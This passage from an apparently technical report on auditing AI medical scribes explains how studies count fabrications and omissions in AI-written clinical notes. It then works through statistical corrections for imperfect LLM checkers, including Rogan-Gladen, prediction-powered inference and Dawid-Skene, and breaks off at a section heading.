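A physician author upheld 20 of 21 verified failures and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12, so false alarms are probably a small part of the strict count of 618. These samples are small, though, and the genuine share could be as low as about three quarters. The clinicians' checks also don't measure how many failures the strict count missed.

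The same two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be genuine errors. In one, the note turned a general warning about meningitis into an observation. The note recorded a rash that did not fade under pressure, although the patient's rash did fade.

The 13 came at random from 1,697 candidates that the models rated highly important but rejected. If the clinicians were right and the draws were independent, at least 79% of that group would be genuine, since a lower share would produce 13 genuine failures out of 13 less than 5% of the time. That would add about 1,350 failures to the 618, more than tripling the count.

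This result may be less reliable than it looks. The clinicians may have accepted whatever they were shown, and two of the 13 concerned the same exchange about medication in notes from two products. The independent clinician spent a median of two minutes on each item and 24 seconds on the fastest, too little time to read a full note and transcript. Some of the verdicts probably rested on the quotations that came with the accusation.

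The authors also have a commercial interest, because they build evaluation tools at Composo, which stands to gain if hospitals worry about scribes' errors and how vendors count them. Their strict instruction makes exaggeration less likely, and they used none of Composo's commercial products to make the measurements. They released the prompts, verdicts and supporting quotations from the transcripts, but withheld the notes because the scribes' terms of service restrict publication. Outsiders can therefore run the method on new notes but can't fully recheck the 618 failures.

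### When clinicians find fewer errors than a model

The clinicians in that study saw only suspected errors. *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes* (Bergman and colleagues, August 2026) compared a model with clinicians who had no list of suspected errors. Fox and colleagues describe it as a simulation of 385 consultations in five countries, each with one note from an AI scribe and one from a clinician. Bergman and colleagues all worked for the scribe's vendor. The model found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, and the clinicians found errors in 6.2%.

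The 18-point gap could come from errors that the clinicians missed, false alarms from the model, or disagreement about what counts as an error. Other evidence suggests that clinicians miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the study of three scribes, cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

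If unaided clinicians caught the same share of faulty notes and raised no false alarms, a flagged rate of 6.2% would correspond to a real rate between 19% and 25%, which is close to the automated reviewer's figure. But reading a short message is a different task from comparing a note with a consultation, so the match may be a coincidence. Planting errors in some of the 385 AI notes would have answered the question much better, because the researchers could then have counted how many each kind of reviewer caught.

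Vendors can choose which of the two figures to advertise. A low rate is not reassuring when the reviewer misses most errors, even though the lower figure sounds more trustworthy because it comes from doctors.

### Added content is easier to find than missing content

Models are better suited to looking for fabrications than for omissions. To measure the difference, Fox and colleagues needed notes whose errors they knew in advance. They considered using clinicians' own notes from two public collections as correct versions, but a model audit found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98 notes. They therefore had models repair the notes, then made copies with a single change that either removed a fact or added or altered one.

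The researchers tested eight ways of prompting a model to judge a note. The prompts differed in whether they asked about missing content, whether they asked for a verdict or a score, and whether the researchers asked once or eight times. The main measure was how often the model scored the flawed copy below the correct one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would give 0.50.

The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Explicitly asking the model to look for missing content helped only a little. One design that did this flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the correct ones.

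Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the model can look up an invented allergy in the transcript because the allergy appears in the note. A missing allergy leaves no text to look up, so the model would first have to come up with the allergy itself.

In their remedy, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether the note includes each one. The method flags a note if a critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single long prompt that followed a similar procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else.

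A study that uses one general prompt to find "errors" will therefore tend to undercount omissions much more than fabrications. It could make a scribe that leaves things out look better than one that records everything and occasionally invents a detail.

The high scores for added content don't mean that a model will find 79% to 94% of fabrications. They come from comparing two versions of the same note, and a real audit has only one. In a separate test on 300 medical texts with physicians' labels, the best of the eight designs found 51.3% of the texts with an error when the researchers allowed it to flag 10% of the correct ones. If 10% of notes contained a fabrication, nearly two thirds of such a checker's flags would be wrong. (Those texts came without a transcript, so a model that has one may do better.)

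Checking claims one at a time against good evidence seems to work better. Chung and colleagues published a later version of their study of hospital summaries in 2026. According to Fox and colleagues, the best version of their checker, which had access to the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. This high agreement doesn't show what share of unsupported statements the checker caught.

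The result also doesn't transfer directly to visit notes, because a hospital summary is supposed to restate what is already in the record, while a visit note contains new information.

### What to fix and what to publish

A model can give different answers to the same question. When Fox and colleagues repeated the run in the companion study, the eight designs gave a note the same verdict as before 93.2% of the time. (The match with the figure from Chung and colleagues is a coincidence.) Even with that much agreement, the overall rate can stay the same while many of the flagged notes change. If a model flags 8% of notes in each of two runs and changes its verdict on 6.8% of all notes, more than 40% of the notes it flags in the first run will not be flagged in the second.

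Some methods give more consistent results than others when repeated. When Fox and colleagues ran their best single-prompt judge three times on the same notes, its score for detecting omissions ranged from 0.53 to 0.65. The scores of two methods that checked one fact at a time varied by no more than 0.03.

The study of three scribes ran its review only once, with a setting that makes the model's answers partly random. Its interval of 27.0% to 35.6% accounts for the choice of consultations but not for this randomness. Repeating the review on a sample would show how much wider the interval should be, and is worth doing at less than a dollar a note.

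Researchers should fix the exact model version before they start and publish it with the rate. An early version of Fox and colleagues' review process, which used three reviews by an older model, upheld 37.3% of candidates. The same arrangement with a newer model upheld 3 of 48 (6%). The notes were different and the second sample was small, so the model may not explain the whole drop, but readers need to know the versions to consider the model change as a possible cause.

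The publication should also include the model's settings and the full prompt, including what the model is told to do when it is unsure. Readers need the settings to know which checker produced the rate, because the same prompt can perform very differently under different settings. With one of the prompts for finding omissions, the model caught 10.3% of them with 9.6% false alarms when it had to answer immediately, and 32.1% with 2.1% false alarms when it could reason first.

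If the model returns a score, the threshold for flagging a note needs testing on notes like those in the study. The same prompt was used with a rule that flagged every note scoring below 10 out of 10. In the full benchmark, at least 90% of the correct notes got a 10. Among notes from the three commercial scribes in which the strict review had found no failure, only 55.8% did, so the rule would have flagged the other 44.2%. Some of those notes may contain real errors that the strict review rejected, but flagging nearly half of the apparently sound notes shows that the threshold does not work as it did on the benchmark.

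Severity grades need a written rubric as well. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same facts without a rubric, the models barely agreed (kappa 0.18). In another test with a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but Fox and colleagues had also changed one of the models and the set of facts.

If researchers publish the rate from every run and each model's separate verdicts, readers can see how much the result depends on chance and on the rule for combining verdicts. But repeat runs can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. To detect those mistakes, researchers need to mix in planted fabrications and claims they know to be sound. The models' verdicts on these also let researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity, which they need to correct the count.

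## Correcting the count when the checker's error rates are known

Researchers can get a usable fabrication rate from a checker that makes mistakes if they know how often it makes them. They subtract the expected number of false alarms from the checker's count and add the expected number of missed fabrications. The method comes from medical screening, where a cheap test is used in place of an expensive one. In 2025 and 2026, several groups adapted it to language models that judge other models' output.

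### Working back from the flagged rate

The flagged rate mixes correct flags with false alarms. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate in the earlier formula for it gives:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags notes without fabrications as often as notes with them. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026) that the formula fails when J is 0, because the flags then contain no information about the true rate.

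Suppose a checker flags 100 of 400 notes, or 25%, and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90:

(0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.70 = 21.4%

At that rate, about 86 notes contain a fabrication. The checker flags 69 of them, plus 31 of the 314 sound notes, which makes 100. Other error rates would give very different answers from the same 100 flags:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
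|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 21.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 25.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 18.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0% |

With a specificity of 0.75, the checker would flag 100 of 400 notes even if all of them were sound.

Dividing the flagged rate by the sensitivity, without accounting for specificity, is correct only if the checker never flags a sound note. The earlier estimate of 19% to 25% for the AI notes in Bergman and colleagues' simulation was calculated this way from a flagged rate of 6.2%. If the clinicians also wrongly flagged 2% of the sound notes, the corrected rate would be 13% to 18%.

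### Why specificity dominates when fabrications are rare

Suppose 150 of 10,000 claims (1.5%) are fabrications, and a checker has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. It correctly flags 120 fabrications and wrongly flags 197 of the 9,850 sound claims. In total it flags 317 claims (3.2%), and about 62% of those flags are false.

The formula recovers the 1.5% if the researchers know both error rates exactly. The next table shows how the estimate changes if they get one rate slightly wrong.

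| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.7% |

A one-point error in the assumed specificity can cut the estimated number of fabrications almost to zero or nearly double it, while a ten-point error in sensitivity changes it little. Specificity applies to the 98.5% of claims that are sound, and sensitivity only to the other 1.5%, so a small error in specificity changes the estimate about 66 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity (0.985 / 0.015). In the example with 400 notes, where fabrications are common, the ratio is about 4.

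Estimating a specificity of 0.98 to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 sound claims. Even then, the error in specificity alone could shift the corrected rate by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction, which is a lot for a rate of 1.5%.

### How precise the corrected rate is

Researchers estimate the error rates from a calibration sample, which is a set of notes that both the checker and human experts have labelled. Suppose experts read 200 more notes, chosen at random from the same collection as the 400:

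| | Checker flags | Checker clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts find a fabrication** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Experts find none** | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| **Total** | 55 | 145 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 40 / 50 = 0.80 and specificity is 135 / 150 = 0.90, but another 200 notes would have given somewhat different figures. The variance of the corrected rate has to include that uncertainty. Write *f* for the flagged rate, *r* for the corrected rate, *n* for the number of notes checked, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of fabricated and sound calibration notes:

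variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

= (0.000469 + 0.000147 + 0.000370) / 0.49 = 0.0020

The standard error is 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval around 21.4% runs from roughly 13% to 30%. Leaving out the two calibration terms would narrow it to 15% to 27%, which understates the uncertainty. Running the checker on 10,000 notes instead of 400 would reduce only the first term, and the interval would still run from about 15% to 28%.

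The formula treats notes as independent. If they cluster by clinician, researchers can resample clinicians in both sets of notes instead.

A few calibration cases can greatly change the corrected rate. Edwards and colleagues illustrate the method with HIV tests of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive. The test's specificity came from another study, in which 1 of 32 uninfected people had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive and −1.0% if two had.

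### Negative estimates

The corrected rate is negative whenever the flagged rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. If the checker in the main example had flagged 32 of 400 notes, or 8%, the formula would give (0.08 − 0.10) / 0.70 = −2.9%. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) write that the method's two main problems are that it often gives negative estimates and that users often treat the error rates as certain.

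A slightly negative result usually means that fabrications are rare and chance pushed the estimate below zero. With the same calibration sample, the 95% interval around −2.9% runs from −11% to 5%. Researchers can report this as an estimate of 0% with an upper limit of about 5%, alongside the uncorrected result. If they later average results from several clinics, they should keep the negative values, because replacing each with zero would raise the average.

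If the whole interval lies below zero, chance is unlikely to explain the negative estimate. The checker probably had a higher specificity on these notes than in the calibration sample, so the researchers need to measure its specificity again.

The simple interval is also unreliable near zero and in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary observations to each count and cuts off values below 0 or above 1. For the 21.4% estimate, it gives about 13% to 31%, almost the same as before. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers, the adjusted interval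 contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every true rate tested. The usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

### Measuring the error rates

Experts have to review a random sample of the notes the checker cleared as well as the notes it flagged. If they read only flagged notes, they learn what share of the flags are right, but not how many fabrications the checker missed.

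The clinicians' checks in the study by Fox and colleagues, for example, don't provide a sensitivity or a specificity, because they covered only possible errors that the models had flagged. The formula therefore can't correct the 31.3% rate.

When only some cleared notes are reviewed, the analysis has to account for how they were chosen. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate this with a hypothetical screening programme in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5.

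Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and was normal for 35 of 60 healthy patients, a specificity of 58%. But each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten such patients, while each one with an abnormal scan represents only about 1.33. Weighting the counts accordingly gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 57% and the corrected specificity is 91%. Statisticians call this distortion verification bias.

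The same numbers could apply to 500 notes, with flags in place of abnormal scans and expert review in place of biopsies. Then 20% of the notes are flagged, and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a fabrication rate of −44% with the unscaled error rates and 23% with the scaled ones.

The 23% can also be calculated without the formula, by dividing the 67 + 50 fabrications by the 500 notes. When experts have sampled both groups from the notes under study, weighting their findings gives the rate directly. Sensitivity and specificity are useful when researchers want to apply the same checker to other notes.

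Scaling up also makes the result depend on very few cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding 1 missed cancer instead of 2 would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Similarly, if an audit reports perfect sensitivity because experts found no fabrications in 40 cleared notes, that is very weak evidence that the checker catches every fabrication.

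Experts can also group notes by a model's confidence and read some from each group, even if that confidence is badly calibrated. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using exam questions with known answers. With 200 labels, the typical error in a model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when each confidence group got labels in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. Equal allocation did worse than a simple random sample, which would have had an error of about 2.8 points, because most answers fell into a few large groups.

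### Borrowed error rates

At a fabrication rate of 1.5%, experts would have to read about 3,300 randomly chosen claims to find 50 fabrications. Planting errors takes much less work, but the measured sensitivity then applies only to errors like the planted ones. A changed dose that contradicts the transcript is easier to catch than an invented symptom that fits the patient's illness.

Specificity measured on a benchmark may not hold for commercial notes either. The prompt discussed earlier passed at least 90% of correct benchmark notes but only 55.8% of apparently sound commercial ones. If those commercial notes were all sound, an auditor who assumed a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 80% would correct the flagged rate from 44.2% to 49%, when the true rate was zero.

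Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error for any set of borrowed rates. In the terms used here:

bias = [true rate × (actual Se − borrowed Se) + (1 − true rate) × (borrowed Sp − actual Sp)] / (borrowed Se + borrowed Sp − 1)

Suppose researchers measure the checker's sensitivity as 0.80 and its specificity as 0.90 on one scribe's notes, then reuse those values for a second scribe, whose wordier notes lower the specificity to 0.85. If the second scribe's true rate is 10%, the correction overstates it by (0.90 × 0.05) / 0.70 = 6.4 percentage points, giving 16.4%. The second scribe would look worse than the first even if the first had a true rate of 15%.

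Such differences can be large. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three model judges that graded AI agents on web tasks. The judges' sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.88 for the shortest third of the agents' work records and 0.18 to 0.48 for the longest third. In their own partly simulated comparison of four agents, estimates corrected with borrowed error rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and none of 250 attempts ranked all four agents correctly. Measuring error rates separately for 48 combinations of length, task and tool use helped only slowly. With 4,800 labels, about a fifth of the work still fell into combinations with too few examples.

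Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversed ranking in real data. Two model judges graded answers to biology questions by two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen 2.5's. One judge had a J of 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. The uncorrected results put Gemma 3 about 12 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened this false deficit to 22 or 33 points, depending on the judge, and neither interval included zero.

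Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing error rates. They point out, and confirm in simulations, that the Rogan-Gladen estimator remains valid when the calibration sample has a different share of correct answers from the data under study. But they assume that the judge's error rate on correct answers is the same in both datasets, as is its error rate on incorrect answers, and this assumption failed in Fiedler's data.

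A checker's error rates may well differ between AI scribes too. The strict review by Fox and colleagues upheld a much larger share of suspected dose errors than of suspected invented examinations. A similar checker could easily have a lower sensitivity for a product that mostly invents examinations. Researchers who compare products should therefore calibrate the checker on each product and report each J with an interval, as Fiedler recommends.

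### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach that doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. A model labels all the notes and experts label a random sample of them. The researchers measure how far the model's rate is from the experts' rate in that sample, then apply the difference to the model's rate everywhere else:

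estimate = model's flagged rate in the other notes + (experts' rate − model's flagged rate) in the sample

In the calibration sample above, experts found fabrications in 25% of the notes and the checker flagged 27.5%, so the correction is −2.5 points. The checker flagged 25% of the other 400 notes, which gives an estimate of 22.5%.

This is an old idea from survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regressions and other quantities. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor model widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate, because the experts' sample measures any bias in the model.

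A refinement in *PPI++* (2023) gives the model a weight:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + weight × (model's rate in the other notes − model's rate in the sample)

Setting the weight to 0 leaves out the model, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The method uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.44 in this example. The table compares the results from the same 600 notes.

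| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's flagged rate, uncorrected | 25.0% | 20.8% to 29.2% |
| Experts' 200 labels alone | 25.0% | 19.0% to 31.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 21.4% | 12.6% to 30.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 22.5% | 16.0% to 29.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference with a weight | 23.9% | 18.9% to 28.9% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it describes how often the checker flags notes rather than how often notes contain fabrications. Rogan-Gladen is the least precise of the other methods because it uses only the two error rates from the calibration sample, and not the sample's fabrication rate (50 of the 200 randomly chosen notes).

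Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also compared the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, using a tenth of the votes for calibration. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide for the weighted method, 35 to 44 for the original method, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

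Rogan-Gladen ignores the fabrication rate in the calibration sample, which is an advantage when that sample isn't representative. Suppose researchers calibrate on 100 fabricated and 100 sound notes. The checker flags 80 of the fabricated notes and 10 of the sound ones, or 45% overall, while the experts' rate is 50%. Prediction-powered inference would add the 5-point difference to the checker's rate on the other 400 notes and estimate 30% for them. Rogan-Gladen would still give 21.4%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this kind of mismatch. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the paper's own calibration method was off by as much as 14 points in either direction.

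Prediction-powered inference is the better choice for auditing one scribe when experts can read a random sample of its notes. Rogan-Gladen makes sense when the only calibration notes have an unrepresentative share of fabrications and there is good reason to think the checker's error rates are the same on those notes as on the audited ones. If experts chose notes at different but known rates, weighting the notes to account for those rates also corrects for the unrepresentative sample. Ameur and colleagues used a weighted version with random expert audits, and its bias was below 0.3 points, while borrowed error rates led to errors of up to 24.5 points in the same comparison.

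Random selection protects the estimate even if all the model judges are wrong in the same way. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested judges that shared a bias, judges whose errors were highly correlated, and judges that all failed together on about 8% of cases, and the intervals remained valid in all three tests.

Ordinary intervals become invalid if auditors keep recalculating them and stop when the result looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases and recalculated a nominal 95% interval after every case. The interval contained the true value at every recalculation in only 53.5% of the audits. A method designed for repeated looks achieved this in 99.5% of the audits, but its intervals were wider.

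### Whether the checker saves any work

In the 600-note example, estimating the fabrication rate from the 200 expert labels alone gave a narrower interval than using those labels only to estimate the checker's error rates and then applying the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Calibrating a judge often saves no human labels compared with checking a random sample directly. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to text questions, and calibration would have saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings. On questions with images, it would not have saved labels in any pairing. Calibrating one judge that was right 84% of the time would still have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat human labels alone on chatbot comparisons, although another judge did on an easier benchmark.

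Both comparisons use the Rogan-Gladen correction. The weighted form of prediction-powered inference is rarely worse than using the experts' labels alone, because it can give a poor checker almost no weight. But its benefit can be small when fabrications are rare. For the checker that flags 3.2% of claims when 1.5% are fabricated, the squared correlation between its labels and the truth is 0.29, so even with unlimited AI-checked claims, the weighted method would reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most 29%. The original method, which uses a weight of 1, would be less precise than ignoring the checker.

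In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The checker in the 600-note example reaches 0.46. Arawjo's software does not apply a correction when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

A checker's count needs correcting even when the checker agrees closely with experts. Arawjo simulated studies that compared two groups using uncorrected judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A slight bias towards one group is enough to cause this, and having more scores makes the false difference look more certain.

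### If the experts are wrong

All these corrections assume that the experts' labels are right. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human judgment as the truth and assume that people have already settled any disagreements.

The labels may come from people with limited experience. *Med-HEAL* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct a language model's grading of answers about patients' records, with error rates from 100 human-verified examples. Two of the study's three reviewers had completed their core clinical rotations, and the third was a first-year student who had not started clinical training.

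When the calibration sample is random, both methods estimate how often the experts would have flagged claims if they had read every note. Suppose 1.5% of claims are fabrications, and experts catch 90% of them but wrongly flag 1% of sound claims. The corrected rate would then settle at 2.3%, more than 50% above the true rate, and adding more notes would only narrow the interval around that wrong figure. Neither method corrects mistakes that the experts and the checker share, such as passing a claim that repeats a transcription error.

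## Estimating the rate when no checker can be taken as correct

The corrections so far need experts whose labels are correct, and often there are none. Researchers who evaluate medical tests have the same problem when no test for a disease is perfect. Their methods estimate a rate from imperfect checkers alone, but each method relies on an assumption in place of correct labels, and the estimate can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

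### Shortcuts that hide the problem

The simplest shortcut is to treat the most trusted reviewer as correct. Every other checker is then marked wrong for catching what that reviewer missed and marked right for making the same mistakes. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, gives a hypothetical example in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. A new test and an imperfect older test each classify 220 people, of whom 51 have a disease. The new test detects 86.3% of cases but appears to detect 90.9% when judged against the older test, mainly because both tests miss the same 6 people.

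When the reference can't be taken as correct, the FDA recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. A study that compares a language model with a single clinician should use these terms too. If the two often disagree, the counts alone can't show whether the model is better or worse than the clinician.

Another shortcut is a composite standard, a fixed rule that combines several imperfect checkers into one reference. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined the rule that counts a case as positive if any test is positive. This rule catches more real cases, but it also includes every test's false positives. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) shows that adding tests can make a composite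 less accurate, and that results measured against a composite vary with how common the disease is.

Both effects can be large for fabrications. Suppose three reviewers each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, their mistakes are independent, and a claim counts as fabricated if any of them flags it. With a true rate of 1.5%, the composite rate is 7.3%, and about four fifths of the flagged claims are not fabricated. A perfect new checker would seem to catch only 20% of fabrications when judged against this standard. With a true rate of 30%, it would seem to catch 88%.

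A composite that includes the checker under test is also biased in that checker's favor. A language model whose judgment counts toward the composite's verdict will tend to agree with that verdict, regardless of the model's accuracy.

In discrepant analysis, researchers send only the disagreements between two checkers to a third and assume that the two are correct wherever they agree. In an FDA example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A perfect third test shows that the new test is right in 8 of the 9 disagreements. Researchers who used those results to correct the older test's results would report agreement on 219 of 220 people, or 99.5%. But the new test is wrong about 8 people: the 1 remaining disagreement and 7 people whom both tests got wrong and nobody rechecked. The correction raises the estimated number of people with the disease from 44 to 46, but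 the true number is 51.

Discrepant analysis can only raise agreement. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of methods for use without a perfect test, says that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis, but it remains in use. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 discrepant results, and positive agreement rose to 95.3% although 34 of them remained unresolved.

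An audit of AI notes has the same bias if an adjudicator reads only the disputed claims.

### Inferring the truth from agreement

A latent class model treats each note's true status, fabricated or sound, as unknown. Fitting the model means finding the fabrication rate and the checkers' error rates that best explain how often each combination of flags occurs. Walter and Irwig reviewed such models in 1988.

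The usual version assumes conditional independence. Among notes with a fabrication, one checker's miss must not make another checker's miss more likely, and among notes without one, a false alarm from one checker must not make a false alarm from another more likely. Checkers then agree more often than chance would predict only because their verdicts all depend on whether the note contains a fabrication.

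The data also need to provide at least as many independent counts as there are unknowns. Two checkers produce four combinations of flags, but only three of the counts are independent because all four add up to the number of notes. There are five unknowns: the fabrication rate and each checker's sensitivity and specificity.

The earlier table of two reviewers has too few counts to determine the true rate. Each reviewer flagged 20 of 1,000 claims, including 10 that both flagged. If neither ever raises a false alarm, each catches half of all fabrications and the true rate is 4%. If they instead catch every fabrication and wrongly flag about 1% of sound claims, the true rate is 1%. Both explanations fit the four counts exactly, as do others in between.

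| Design | Independent counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers, one set of notes | 3 | 5 |
| Two checkers, two sets of notes | 6 | 6 |
| Three checkers, one set of notes | 7 | 7 |
| Four checkers, one set of notes | 15 | 9 |

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter proposed the two-set design in 1980. The second set adds three counts but only one unknown, its own fabrication rate. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) calls the assumptions behind the design the Hui–Walter paradigm. The checkers' errors must be independent, and each checker must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. The two fabrication rates must also differ, as *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* explains. If they were equal, the second set would only repeat the first.

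An auditor could use notes from two clinics, or from telephone and in-person visits, but the checkers' error rates may well differ between them. Suppose 10% of notes at one clinic and 30% at another contain a fabrication. Two checkers each have a sensitivity of 0.80 at both clinics, but their specificity is 0.95 at the first and 0.90 at the second, where the notes are wordier. A Hui–Walter analysis would estimate fabrication rates of 14% and 42%. The auditor couldn't tell from the fit that these estimates were wrong, because they would fit the data perfectly.

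### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

With three checkers, one set of notes is enough to estimate the fabrication rate. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for fitting the model. The method works with any number of checkers and alternates between estimating which notes contain fabrications and estimating how accurate the checkers are.

Suppose checkers A, B and C read the same 1,000 notes. The second column of the table shows how many notes each combination of them flagged.

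| Flagged by | Notes | Chance of a fabrication, first round | Chance of a fabrication, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 87 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| A and B | 59 | 95% | 97% |
| A and C | 25 | 79% | 84% |
| B and C | 13 | 68% | 70% |
| A only | 49 | 15% | 28% |
| B only | 41 | 9% | 15% |
| C only | 75 | 2% | 3% |
| Nobody | 651 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The algorithm can start from a majority vote. Of the 1,000 notes, 184 have flags from at least two checkers, so the starting rate is 18.4%. Checker A flagged 171 of those 184, for a sensitivity of 92.9%, and 49 of the other 816, for a false-alarm rate of 6.0%. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of 86.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.0% for B, and a sensitivity of 67.9% and a false-alarm rate of 9.2% for C.

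Next, the algorithm uses these figures to calculate how likely each note is to contain a fabrication. Take the notes that only A flagged. Either the note contains a fabrication that A caught and B and C missed, or it is sound and A raised a false alarm while B and C did not:

fabricated: 0.184 × 0.929 × 0.136 × 0.321 = 0.0075

sound: 0.816 × 0.060 × 0.950 × 0.908 = 0.0422

chance of a fabrication = 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.0422) = 15%

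The algorithm then recalculates the rates, using these chances to count each note as partly fabricated and partly sound. The 49 notes that only A flagged count as about 7 fabricated notes and 42 sound ones. Adding up all eight rows gives a new fabrication rate of 18.5%, and C's sensitivity falls to 63.2%. The algorithm uses the new rates to update the chances, then repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation.

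The final estimate of the fabrication rate is 19.8%. For checkers A, B and C, the estimated sensitivities are 91%, 80% and 60%, and the estimated specificities are 95%, 95% and 90%. A flag from A alone is therefore much stronger evidence of a fabrication than a flag from C alone, although a majority vote would treat the two the same.

These counts come from an invented collection with a true rate of 20% and sensitivities of 90%, 80% and 60%. The algorithm's estimates are almost exactly these values, though it wasn't given them. The estimates are this accurate because the three checkers' mistakes were independent.

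Researchers now use the algorithm on language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a version in which each model, or each way of prompting one model, counts as a separate rater. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the algorithm to measure how uncertain a panel's verdict is.

### When two judges share false alarms

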